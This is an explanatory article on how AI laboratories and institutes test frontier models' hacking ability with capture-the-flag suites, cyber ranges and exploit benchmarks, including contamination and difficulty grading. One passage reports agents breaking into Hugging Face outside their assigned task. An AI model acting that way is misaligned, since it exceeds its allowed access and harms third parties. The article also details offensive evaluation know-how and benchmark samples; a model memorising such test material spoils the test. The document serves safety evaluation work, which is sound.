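# Capture-the-flag tests for hacking ability before the release of frontier AI models

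## What a capture-the-flag test is and why laboratories run it before release

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking exercise in which participants prove they have succeeded by recovering a hidden string of text called the flag. Students and security professionals have competed in these exercises since the 1990s. AI laboratories and government institutes now give them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before release to learn how well the models can hack. A model that can find flaws in a program for its owner can also find them for a thief, so laboratories want to measure this ability while they can still choose who gets the model and with what protections.

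### The contest behind the test

The name "capture the flag" (CTF) comes from the outdoor game. The security conference DEF CON has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996, and *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 879 public events. In the usual format, called Jeopardy after the television quiz, organisers write a set of independent, artificial challenges, and teams solve them for points in any order. In the other common format, attack-defence, teams compete for control of the same machines. The tests that laboratories run on models are based on the Jeopardy format.

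A Jeopardy challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. Most events include the same five categories. In a web challenge, the player manipulates a site's pages or database to get the flag. In binary exploitation (players write "pwn", from "own"), the player looks for an input that makes a running program misbehave; in the harder challenges, the player has no copy of the code. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a compiled program does, which is difficult because a person can hardly read compiled code. Cryptography challenges involve an encrypted message or a faulty implementation of a cipher. In forensics, the flag is in a damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

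Janse van Rensburg and Baker observed that difficult events favour binary exploitation, web and reverse engineering, the categories closest to real attacks, while beginners' events include more puzzles. Tests for models draw on the same categories. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, gives every model the same set of challenges, called a suite. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite's 95 narrow tasks cover reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

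The flag usually has a published format, such as a fixed word followed by text in curly brackets, so the player knows when the challenge is over and a computer can check the answer without a judge. Some organisers use a joke or a pun as the text, but a player who has recovered half of it can then guess the rest. A random string prevents this, and is the better choice for testing language models because they are trained largely to complete unfinished text.

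### One challenge from start to finish

In a hypothetical challenge for beginners, the tester puts two files on a fresh computer. The tester tells the model that a baker has encrypted her recipe and asks it to recover the flag, which has the form `FLAG{...}`.

A language model on its own produces text and cannot open a file. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives it tools (here a command line and a way to submit an answer), a memory of the steps so far, and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

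The model first writes a command to list the files. The scaffold runs it and returns two file names, `recipe.txt` and `note.txt`. The model's next command prints both files. The note says "same shift as Caesar", and the recipe ends with `IODJ{ubh_4471}`. Caesar's cipher moved each letter three places along the alphabet, so the model writes a short script that does the same and gets `LRGM{xek_4471}`. This does not have the required form because the script moved the letters forwards instead of back. After seeing the output, the model reverses the direction and gets `FLAG{rye_4471}`. It submits this string, and a scoring program confirms that it matches the stored answer.

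The tests take place in a sandbox, a computer environment that the tester has isolated from other systems. In AISI's tests of late 2026, this included switching off the internet, as the institute explains in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. It ends when the agent submits the flag, gives up or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use in a run. The baker's recipe should need a few thousand tokens, but the caps in real suites are far higher. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 post about a model from the laboratory Anthropic, reports a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the easier tiers and 50 million on the two hardest.

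The scaffold can greatly affect a result. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven contests designed mainly for humans and reported the results in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). In one of them, PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the details of each challenge into a chat window. It did much better with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with the usual security tools. In another contest, the researcher in charge started the agent 32 minutes late. Claude then read the challenge files and submitted flags without his help, solving 19 of 20 challenges.

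AISI has measured the same effect. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, and the model's score on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A CTF score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and token budget.

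### Why the format suits screening

The first attraction is that nobody has to judge the answer. AISI's chemistry and biology tests show the alternative: there, other language models grade open-ended replies, and the institute counts the reliability of those graders among the things it is still working on. With a flag, the string matches or it does not. (Whether the agent came by the string honestly is a separate matter.)

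A tester can also reset the sandbox and run the challenge again. Repeated runs matter because a model may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI normally repeated each task ten times per model.

The cost of a run depends on the challenge's difficulty, and can be roughly estimated from a much larger test, AISI's simulated company network Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and $168 in its median run on that network. At the same average price per token, a run that used its full budget of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and one that used 50 million would cost about $115. Easy challenges are therefore cheap to repeat hundreds of times, while a run on a hard one is not especially cheap but still costs far less than a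 week of an expert's time.

The exercise should harm nobody as long as the agent stays inside the sandbox, because the target is artificial and no one depends on it. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while working on a task the company had set them. OpenAI later based a test on the incident to measure whether an agent leaves a service outside its assignment alone.

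Capture-the-flag challenges also range from school-level exercises to problems that most specialists can't solve. This range is useful to testers, but readers can learn very little from a solve rate unless they know how hard the challenges were. In March 2025 Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges (78%) at PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, and finished in the top 3% of teams. In April it entered PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier and solved nothing at either.

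### What the format leaves out

In the baker's challenge, the agent knows from the start which computer to attack and that a way in exists. A real intruder has to find out both alone. Every CTF gives the agent this kind of help to some degree. Because a flag guarantees that a solution exists, persistence always has a chance of succeeding, whereas a real attacker may spend a month on a system with no flaw within reach. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the agent chooses a target or judges when to abandon it.

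Capture-the-flag tests also don't measure stealth. In the sandbox, an agent can try a thousand passwords or crash the same service forty times without setting off an alarm or facing a defender who fights back. Anthropic's contests did include two rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where the organisers attack the teams' networks live and change tactics as they go. Claude, playing defence, came 10th of 28 and later 6th of 9. The other contests used static challenges, in which nobody locks out an intruder or repairs a flaw partway through. Most CTFs also involve little deception of people, although a convincing email is a common way into a real company.

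CTFs are also shorter than real attacks. AISI points out that even an expert-level CTF tests specific skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts weeks. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly argues in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that single tasks are very useful for measuring one capability but insufficient for judging an operation that chains many.

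Most of these omissions make the challenge easier than a real attack. A model that fails a whole suite, with good tools and a generous budget, is therefore unlikely to manage a serious intrusion by itself, and a model that solves the suite needs a harder test. But a contrived cipher puzzle can be harder than getting into a neglected server whose owner never changed the default password, so failure on hard CTFs is less reassuring about badly defended targets than about well-defended ones.

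### Where the test falls in a release

During development a laboratory saves successive versions of a model, known as checkpoints. Each test applies to only one checkpoint, so a good result on an early one can be out of date before the model is released. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to finish (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

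The laboratory's own staff test the model first. Government institutes and contractors may then get access, often to a version without the public version's safeguards, because refusals would hide the ability being measured. The laboratory uses the results to make a decision under its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. At release, the laboratory publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests.

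In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the framework's category for models that can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. It therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. In September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold and launched it with stronger protections. Some of these were internal, because a dangerous model is a risk inside the laboratory even before release. They included stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints, and monitoring of everything the model does.

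The timetable for its successor was tighter. AISI began its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and finished them three days later, using a version that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, with a separate section for the evaluations that informed the Critical assessment. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the verdict, which was again Critical. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) became public on 1 December, two weeks after the card. The four days between the end of AISI's test and the card's publication left little time to change plans in response to a surprising result, although OpenAI had already placed the previous model in its highest category.

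If a laboratory tested a model only after release, its hacking ability would be available before the safeguards were. A late discovery is even worse if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). AISI notes that a developer cannot patch weaknesses in the safeguards of a model it no longer hosts.

### From chat questions to real software

AISI began tracking models' cyber ability in 2023, at first by asking them questions in chat and examining the answers. Irregular recalls multiple-choice questions from the same period. Such tests could show what a model knew about hacking, but not whether it could hack. CTFs tested whether it could, and at first they were hard enough to challenge the models. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which a person with less than a year's experience can do.

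By 2025 the best models completed half of them, and AISI tested the first model to solve any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the score on CTF challenges at OpenAI rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level attempts. Testers can't use a suite to distinguish between new models if they all score near the top, and by then testers had begun to look for something harder.

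They found it partly in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest range, which has no deliberately planted attack route. As in the old format, the agent proves success by recovering a string, in this case the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

The other direction was to test models on software that people use. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Tests on real systems also leave more room for scores to rise. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges of this kind,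 while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

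## Building or choosing a suite of challenges

Testers have to keep using a suite, including its flaws, for as long as they want to compare new models with earlier ones. They first decide which skills the suite should cover and how to rate the difficulty of its challenges. They can then use public challenges or write private ones, and either way they need to check that every challenge has a working solution.

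### Which skills to cover

The easiest way to build a suite is to reuse challenges from past competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, in the five usual categories plus a miscellaneous one. It uses professional-level contests because earlier public suites relied on material for students. InterCode-CTF, for example, has 100 problems from the high-school contest PicoCTF. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) has 200 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual security competition.

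The mix of challenges in a suite built this way reflects the organisers' tastes. NYU CTF Bench has 52 cryptography challenges and 51 in reverse engineering, but only 19 in web and 15 in forensics. A model that failed every web challenge could still score 90.5%, yet *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes web services as the most common target in real security assessments. A score for each category is therefore more useful than the total.

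*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) bases its challenges on what attackers do, using ATT&CK, a widely adopted catalogue from the American organisation MITRE. ATT&CK sorts 637 techniques and sub-techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving from one machine to the next and carrying data out. The benchmark has 15 new challenges across these tactics. They cover more of an attack than five contest categories do, but they are a small sample of the 637 techniques, and some are heavily simplified. In the phishing challenge, the simulated target opens every link it receives by email, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone to click.

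Google DeepMind also wrote its own challenges and has published 13 of them. They cover flaws in web applications, databases, password guessing, the use of ready-made exploits, and ways to turn an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's, according to *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a page in Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for AISI's Inspect software.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own tests, Ghanem (2025) observed that capture-the-flag challenges mostly run on Linux servers, while company networks also use Windows. Writing Windows challenges takes skills that people who write for contests may not have. He also said that contests leave out much of the slow work of exploring a network because players would find it boring, although this work is some of what he most wants to measure.

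Rani and colleagues tried to restore one missing skill, choosing a target. They put 40 vulnerable web services in a single environment and left the agent to work out what was there and where to begin. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models, recovering 11 correct flags. To learn how much of the difficulty came from choosing targets, a tester would also have to run the same 40 challenges one at a time.

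### The main suites

| Suite | Challenges | Origin | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40, or 39 in Inspect Evals | Four professional-level contests, 2022–2024 | Yes |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | PicoCTF, a high-school contest | Yes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, a university contest, 2017–2023 | Yes |
| 3CB | 15 | New challenges based on ATT&CK | 11 of the 15 |
| Google DeepMind's in-house set | 13 published | New challenges | Yes |
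| Irregular's Atomic suite | 22 | Irregular | No |
| AISI's narrow suite | 96 | Commissioned or adapted by AISI | No |

AISI's suite had 95 tasks when the institute tested GPT-5.5. It had 96 by the summer of 2026, when AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models. AISI used a fixed subset of 70 tasks to keep its comparison with older models fair. Irregular's suite is much smaller, with 22 challenges, and Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

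Some sources say Cybench has 40 challenges and others say 39, because there are two versions. Zhang and colleagues published 40. In March 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals removed a login challenge called MOTP from their version. According to the list of changes in Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, they were concerned about its licence, the GPL, which sets conditions for anyone who redistributes the code. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) used the Inspect Evals version in *Beyond Success Rate*, so they count 39.

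The missing challenge hardly affects a score, since each one is worth about two and a half percentage points. The prompt matters more. Cybench has an easy and a hard version for each challenge, which differ in how much they tell the agent. Kassianik and colleagues used the hard version, while other researchers have used the easy one. Two Cybench scores may therefore come from different tests even when the number of challenges is the same.

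### How to grade difficulty

A tester who knows how hard each challenge is for people can say roughly whose work a model can do. Cybench measures this difficulty by first solve time, or how long the fastest human team in the original contest took to solve the challenge. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They cost the tester nothing, and they come from people who were trying to win.

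First solve times also predicted how well agents would do, at least in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and without extra guidance, none solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded.

However, a first solve time depends on which teams competed and how they worked. A strong field lowers the time, and a team that leaves an easy challenge until later may raise it. Several teammates may also have worked on the challenge together. The same first solve time can therefore reflect different levels of difficulty at different contests, and it is not the time that an ordinary specialist would need.

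NYU CTF Bench keeps the points, from 1 to 500, that CSAW's challenge writers assigned. Shao and colleagues describe these as a subjective but experienced assessment. The writers already know the solutions, so they can't easily judge how long others will take to find them.

AISI measures its tasks by the time an expert would need to complete them. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also uses these times to calculate the length of task a model can complete reliably.

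If testers have the resources, timing an expert on a task is better than estimating how long it would take, because someone has done the task under known conditions. But timing is slow, and experts differ, so a single result may be far from the average. Estimating takes much less work and can cover every task in the suite, but an estimate may be far too high or too low, and nobody will find out until someone solves the task.

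Timing experts on long tasks is expensive, so the difficulty grades are least certain for the hardest tasks. AISI has only six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more, none of them longer than 12 hours, and it has few human timings for them. These are the tasks testers most need to tell the strongest models apart, but Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

AISI also sorts its tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need. The subset of 70 has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts. Another 25 are at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years' experience) and 8 at expert level (over ten years). The expert tier is so small that reliably solving one more task raises a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

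The definitions of the tiers are less stable than the tasks. AISI's comparison of open and closed models defines an apprentice as someone with roughly one to three years' experience, but its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used the word for someone with less than one year. A reader who finds "apprentice level" in two AISI documents should check the definition in each.

All of these measures describe difficulty for people, but models find different things hard. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult. Irregular's results for its newest suite, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, illustrate the mismatch. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, so its success rate barely changed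 across the three grades. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, Elite, which suggests that challenges in that grade are harder for models too.

Difficulty grades can't separate two models that both fail, so Zhang and colleagues split each Cybench challenge into steps and gave each step a question. In the MOTP challenge, the agent first has to name the file that contains the login details, later the file that contains the flaw, and finally the flag. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the flag, but named the wrong file for the flaw. Testers can use these partial scores to see progress before a model can solve a challenge alone. But the questions also point the agent towards the solution, so a flag found with their help is weaker evidence of ability than one found without it.

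### How solutions leak into training data

After a contest, players often publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge, and a model's training data may include them. The presence of a task's solution in training data is called contamination, and it means that a correct flag may be evidence of memory instead of skill. Sometimes the flag itself is online. For example, Zhang and colleagues print the flag for the challenge MOTP in the paper that introduced Cybench.

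Kassianik and colleagues looked for contamination in another kind of security test, BOTS v1, a public set of questions about intrusions at a fictional company that models are meant to answer by searching the company's logs. Without the tools for searching the logs, some models still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. The share varied from model to model, so contamination in a public test may change how models rank as well as raise their scores. BOTS v1 dates from 2017 and tests defence, so the size of the effect may be different for newer hacking challenges, but contest write-ups can also end up in training data.

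Choosing recent challenges makes it less likely that a model saw the solutions in training. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the models tested. This protection weakens as models are trained on newer data. A model with training data that runs into 2025 could have seen solutions to all 40 tasks.

New challenges won't have appeared in models' training data, which was one reason for creating 3CB. Once published, they can end up in the training data of later models, so the developers released 11 and held back four. If a later model did much better on the public challenges than on the hidden ones, it might have seen the public ones in training, although four hidden challenges are too few to prove much.

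Google DeepMind's challenges have a narrower protection. Inspect Evals has replaced each flag in the public files with a placeholder so that web scrapers do not collect it. The real flags are inside the ready-made system images that the tester downloads. This keeps the flags out of a model's training data, but blog posts explaining how to get them could still be included.

Live competitions are another source of new challenges. When Anthropic enters Claude in one, the organisers have usually just written the challenges, and hundreds of people attempt them at the same time. But each competition has different challenges and opponents, so the results can't replace those from a fixed suite.

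Kassianik and colleagues also mention controls that exclude test material from training. These controls depend on cooperation from the developers whose models are being tested.

### An experiment with rewritten challenges

Testers can also rewrite old challenges so that a model has not seen the exact text before. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that does this automatically for challenges written in Python. The rewritten code looks different but does the same thing, so the same solution still works.

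Researchers started with 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, and made 24 versions of each, including the original. They used a program to replace the names of variables and functions with unrelated words in some versions, and to insert misleading comments, functions that served no purpose, or loops that could never run in others. Another version combined all the kinds of insertion. For the most drastic rewrites, they used a separate tool that also encrypts the text inside a program and compresses the code, so a reader has to unpack it before reading it.

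The researchers tested 13 configurations of nine models, released between June and December 2025, on every version. Each configuration had five runs at each version, with up to 200,000 tokens and three chances to submit the flag per run. There were 24,960 runs in total, or 1,040 for each type of rewriting.

| Version of the challenge | Runs that ended with the flag |
|---|---|
| As published | 98.0% |
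| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% |
| Conditions inserted | 95.1% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% |
| Names replaced and all four combined | 55.7% |
| Encrypted and compressed | 28.4% |

Replacing the names made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on a familiar word in the code. Combining the insertions hurt performance much more than any single insertion did. The models also made nearly twice as many tool calls on these versions as on the originals.

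Almost all failures (97.9%) happened because the model ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags, so the lower scores may partly reflect the token budget. In one run on a compressed version, a DeepSeek model identified the steps needed but made a syntax error in its unpacking script, then used much of its budget on other approaches before it produced a working script.

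The 28.4% success rate on the encrypted versions also overstates how well the models handled encrypted code. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only has to run the supplied program to get the flag, and rewriting the code does not make this any harder. Nearly all the models solved every version of these three. If the models always solved them, their success rate on the encrypted versions of the other 13 was only about 12%.

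These results are some evidence against the simplest form of contamination, in which a model has memorised the flag. The rewriting leaves the flag unchanged, so a model that knew it could have submitted it without reading the code. The steep fall on the encrypted versions suggests that models seldom did this. However, a model may have remembered the method from a write-up, since the method was the same in every version and changing the names would not hide a familiar type of cipher.

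The results are also limited evidence about hard challenges. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that models could already solve, because a score of zero can't drop any further. This left only two of the 18 Cybench tasks they considered. A tester who wanted to use rewriting as a defence would also need to change the flag, and preferably the flaw too.

### What public and private suites each cost

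Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public suite, read the challenges and argue about whether they measure the right thing. Honarvar and colleagues did all three with InterCode-CTF. They found a mistake in the official solution to one challenge, reported it to the maintainers, and argued that testers should drop the three challenges that only require the model to run a program. Public contests also come with human results, which is why, according to Ghanem, AISI found public challenges worth adapting even though their solutions were online.

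But public suites risk contamination, and the best models soon solve nearly every challenge in them. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues. New public suites are also less independent than they appear, because their builders draw on the same sources. Of the 40 challenges in CTFExplorer, 32 come from NYU CTF Bench or from contest series that Cybench also used.

A private suite stays out of models' training data for longer, and its owner can design it around a particular danger. AISI commissioned its first private challenges before it began adapting public ones. According to Ghanem, the institute thought it understood the risks it wanted to measure better than a contest organiser would. But no contest had supplied human results for the new challenges, so AISI had to find people to attempt them.

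Outsiders have to take most of a private suite on trust. They can read AISI's descriptions of the tiers and the number of tasks in each, but they can't inspect an expert-level task to check whether it is that difficult. They are also unlikely to notice if a task is faulty.

Private challenges can leak too, because a model usually runs on its developer's computers and the tester has to send the text of each challenge there. Kassianik and colleagues list this kind of leakage among the things testers need to guard against. Whether a suite stays private therefore depends on the arrangement between the tester and the developer.

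The best compromise is probably to use both a public and a private suite. A tester can report results on the public suite, which others can repeat, and keep the private one for the comparison that informs the release decision. 3CB does this within a single suite by keeping some challenges public and others hidden, but on a very small scale.

### Checking that each challenge works

No model solves a broken challenge, so in the results it looks the same as a very hard one. If the server never starts or a file is missing, the tester may conclude that models lack a skill when they never had a chance to show it.

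Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to every Cybench challenge to catch such faults. Each script solves its challenge automatically and obtains the flag. Their system runs the scripts routinely, and a separate probe confirms that each challenge's server responds. Inspect Evals has kept solution scripts for its version of Cybench and provides a command that runs them, so a laboratory can check the challenges in its own sandbox before it pays to run a model on them.

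Old challenges need more work because the software they depend on changes. Shao and colleagues began with 568 challenges from CSAW and validated 200 by hand. Some of the older ones ran only with outdated versions of other programs, and some files had gone missing since the contest. They packaged each working challenge with the software it needs so that later updates would not break it.

Even a widely used suite can have gaps. Honarvar and colleagues had to leave out several InterCode-CTF challenges when checking whether their rewritten versions still worked. Some contained deliberate syntax errors that the researchers' program could not process, and others had missing or broken solution scripts.

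A working solution script doesn't guarantee a fair test. The script may use a tool that the agent lacks, or a fault may appear only when a model takes an unexpected route. In a funding proposal on the grants platform Manifund, the Inspect Evals team describes feedback it received in 2025 from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Users did not fully trust the ready-made tests and were running their own quality checks, so several organisations were repeating the same work. Some faults crashed a test and were obvious, but others, such as badly configured tools, left it running and produced a score that looked normal.

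## Adding tasks built on real software vulnerabilities

Tasks built on real vulnerabilities use flaws that programmers left by accident in software that people use, rather than flaws planted for a capture-the-flag challenge. The software is also much larger than in those challenges, so the model first has to work out where to look. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large set of such tasks, the median project has 1,117 files and about 390,000 lines of code.

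By September 2026 OpenAI relied mainly on tests built on real software vulnerabilities. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its internal CTF challenges because they were saturated, meaning that models solved nearly all of them. It retired CVE-Bench for the same reason, even though CVE-Bench used real vulnerabilities. Tests on real software are closer to an actual attack, but they can still become saturated.

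### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Suppose a photo viewer crashes when it opens an image with a very long caption. A tester could tell the model about the caption and ask it to reproduce the flaw by making an image that causes the crash. The tester could instead provide the crashing image and ask whether the flaw matters, which is called triage. A harder task is to make an image that gets the viewer to run a command the model chooses. That image would be an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. The tester could also provide only the viewer and ask the model to find a flaw.

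| Task | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers this flaw and no other |
| Triage | A crash or a report, with the code | A correct verdict on whether the flaw is real, new, exploitable and serious |
| Exploitation | A known flaw, often with an input that triggers it | A forbidden result, such as reading a protected file |
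| Discovery | The software and sometimes a goal | A flaw that nobody had reported, or an attack that reaches the goal |

### Reproducing a known flaw

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws were found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs enormous numbers of random inputs and records the ones that cause errors. The model gets the code as it was before the flaw was fixed, along with a description of the flaw that is typically about 24 words long. It must then write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit an attempt, see the result and try again.

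The tester runs each input on two copies of the program, one from before the repair and one from after it. Both contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The input has to crash the old copy but not the repaired one. If both crash, the model has probably hit a different flaw. This method doesn't require a judge, but it only works for flaws that sanitizers can detect, so CyberGym is mostly limited to memory errors in C and C++ programs.

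A tester can also give the model more or less help. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when it got only the code, and about 9% in the standard setting, which adds the description. It did better still when it also got a record of where the program crashed, or the patch (the code change that repaired the flaw). Reports of a CyberGym score should therefore state how much help the model got.

The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. By June 2026 the top scores were much higher and close together. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, which relays figures from OpenAI, lists GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. A newer set, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to cover finding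 a flaw, triggering it and writing the patch. It includes 920 flaws in 139 projects.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

A crash stops a program, whereas an exploit can give an attacker control of it. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can exploit flaws in 40 web applications. Each flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called CVEs, and has a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. The agent succeeds if a grading program detects that it has achieved any one of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours per flaw to rebuild the application and write a reference exploit, which helps explain why there are only 40.

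CVE-Bench has two settings. In the "one-day" setting the agent gets the published description of the flaw, and in the "zero-day" setting it doesn't. A zero-day is properly a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, but the flaws in CVE-Bench have been public since 2024, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them even if the tester provides none.

The best agents in the original paper exploited 13% of the flaws. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but on version 1.0 of the benchmark. Auditors had found problems with the validity of that version's grading, which the maintainers addressed in version 2.0. In a later version, uploading a file also no longer counted as success, and the agent had to run code on the server.

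*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a short description of the flaw and the patch, but no input that triggers it. Lee and Brumley award credit for 16 steps, grouped in five tiers, instead of a single pass or fail.

| What the model demonstrated | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
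| Reached the repaired code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained control of memory inside V8's walled-off area | 35 | 13 |
| Got past that wall | 21 | 2 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 |

(The numbers are flaws out of 41, counting the best of three attempts.)

These models would have looked fairly similar in a test that stopped at the crash, but at the last step, running their own code, the score was 18 to 0. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley gave it OpenAI's command-line scaffold, so the scaffold mattered, but much less than the choice of model.

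V8's usual protections stayed on. The grading program also changed the relevant memory addresses and secret values between rounds, and a step counted only if it worked in every round. Models submitted 429 inputs containing a fixed address, and the fixed address earned no credit in any of them. Lee and Brumley do not grade what an attacker would still have to do after the last step, such as avoiding detection or making the exploit work on an unknown version of the browser.

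*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, not the patch. It has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a flag.

A model gets credit only if it captures the flag and a second agent, after reading the record of the run, confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 and got credit for 120. In most of the uncredited runs, the model had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. The stricter count is fairer for comparing models on the same problems, and it suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The number of flags is also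 important for judging danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Those results come from tests with the standard protections switched off. When the researchers switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. An ExploitGym score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the protections were on.

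The highest achievable score is also unclear. Not every flaw in ExploitGym has a reference exploit, and some may be impossible to exploit. Across the paper's experiments, at least one run succeeded on 239 of the 898 flaws. A model that scores 50% may therefore have exploited well over half of the flaws that can be exploited.

### Finding an unknown flaw

When the flaw is unknown, there is no reference solution. Irregular built a test suite for such cases, and Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* covered the release of the suite's first version in June 2026. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the targets are real systems such as phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries, with their normal defences where the test set-up allows. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look.

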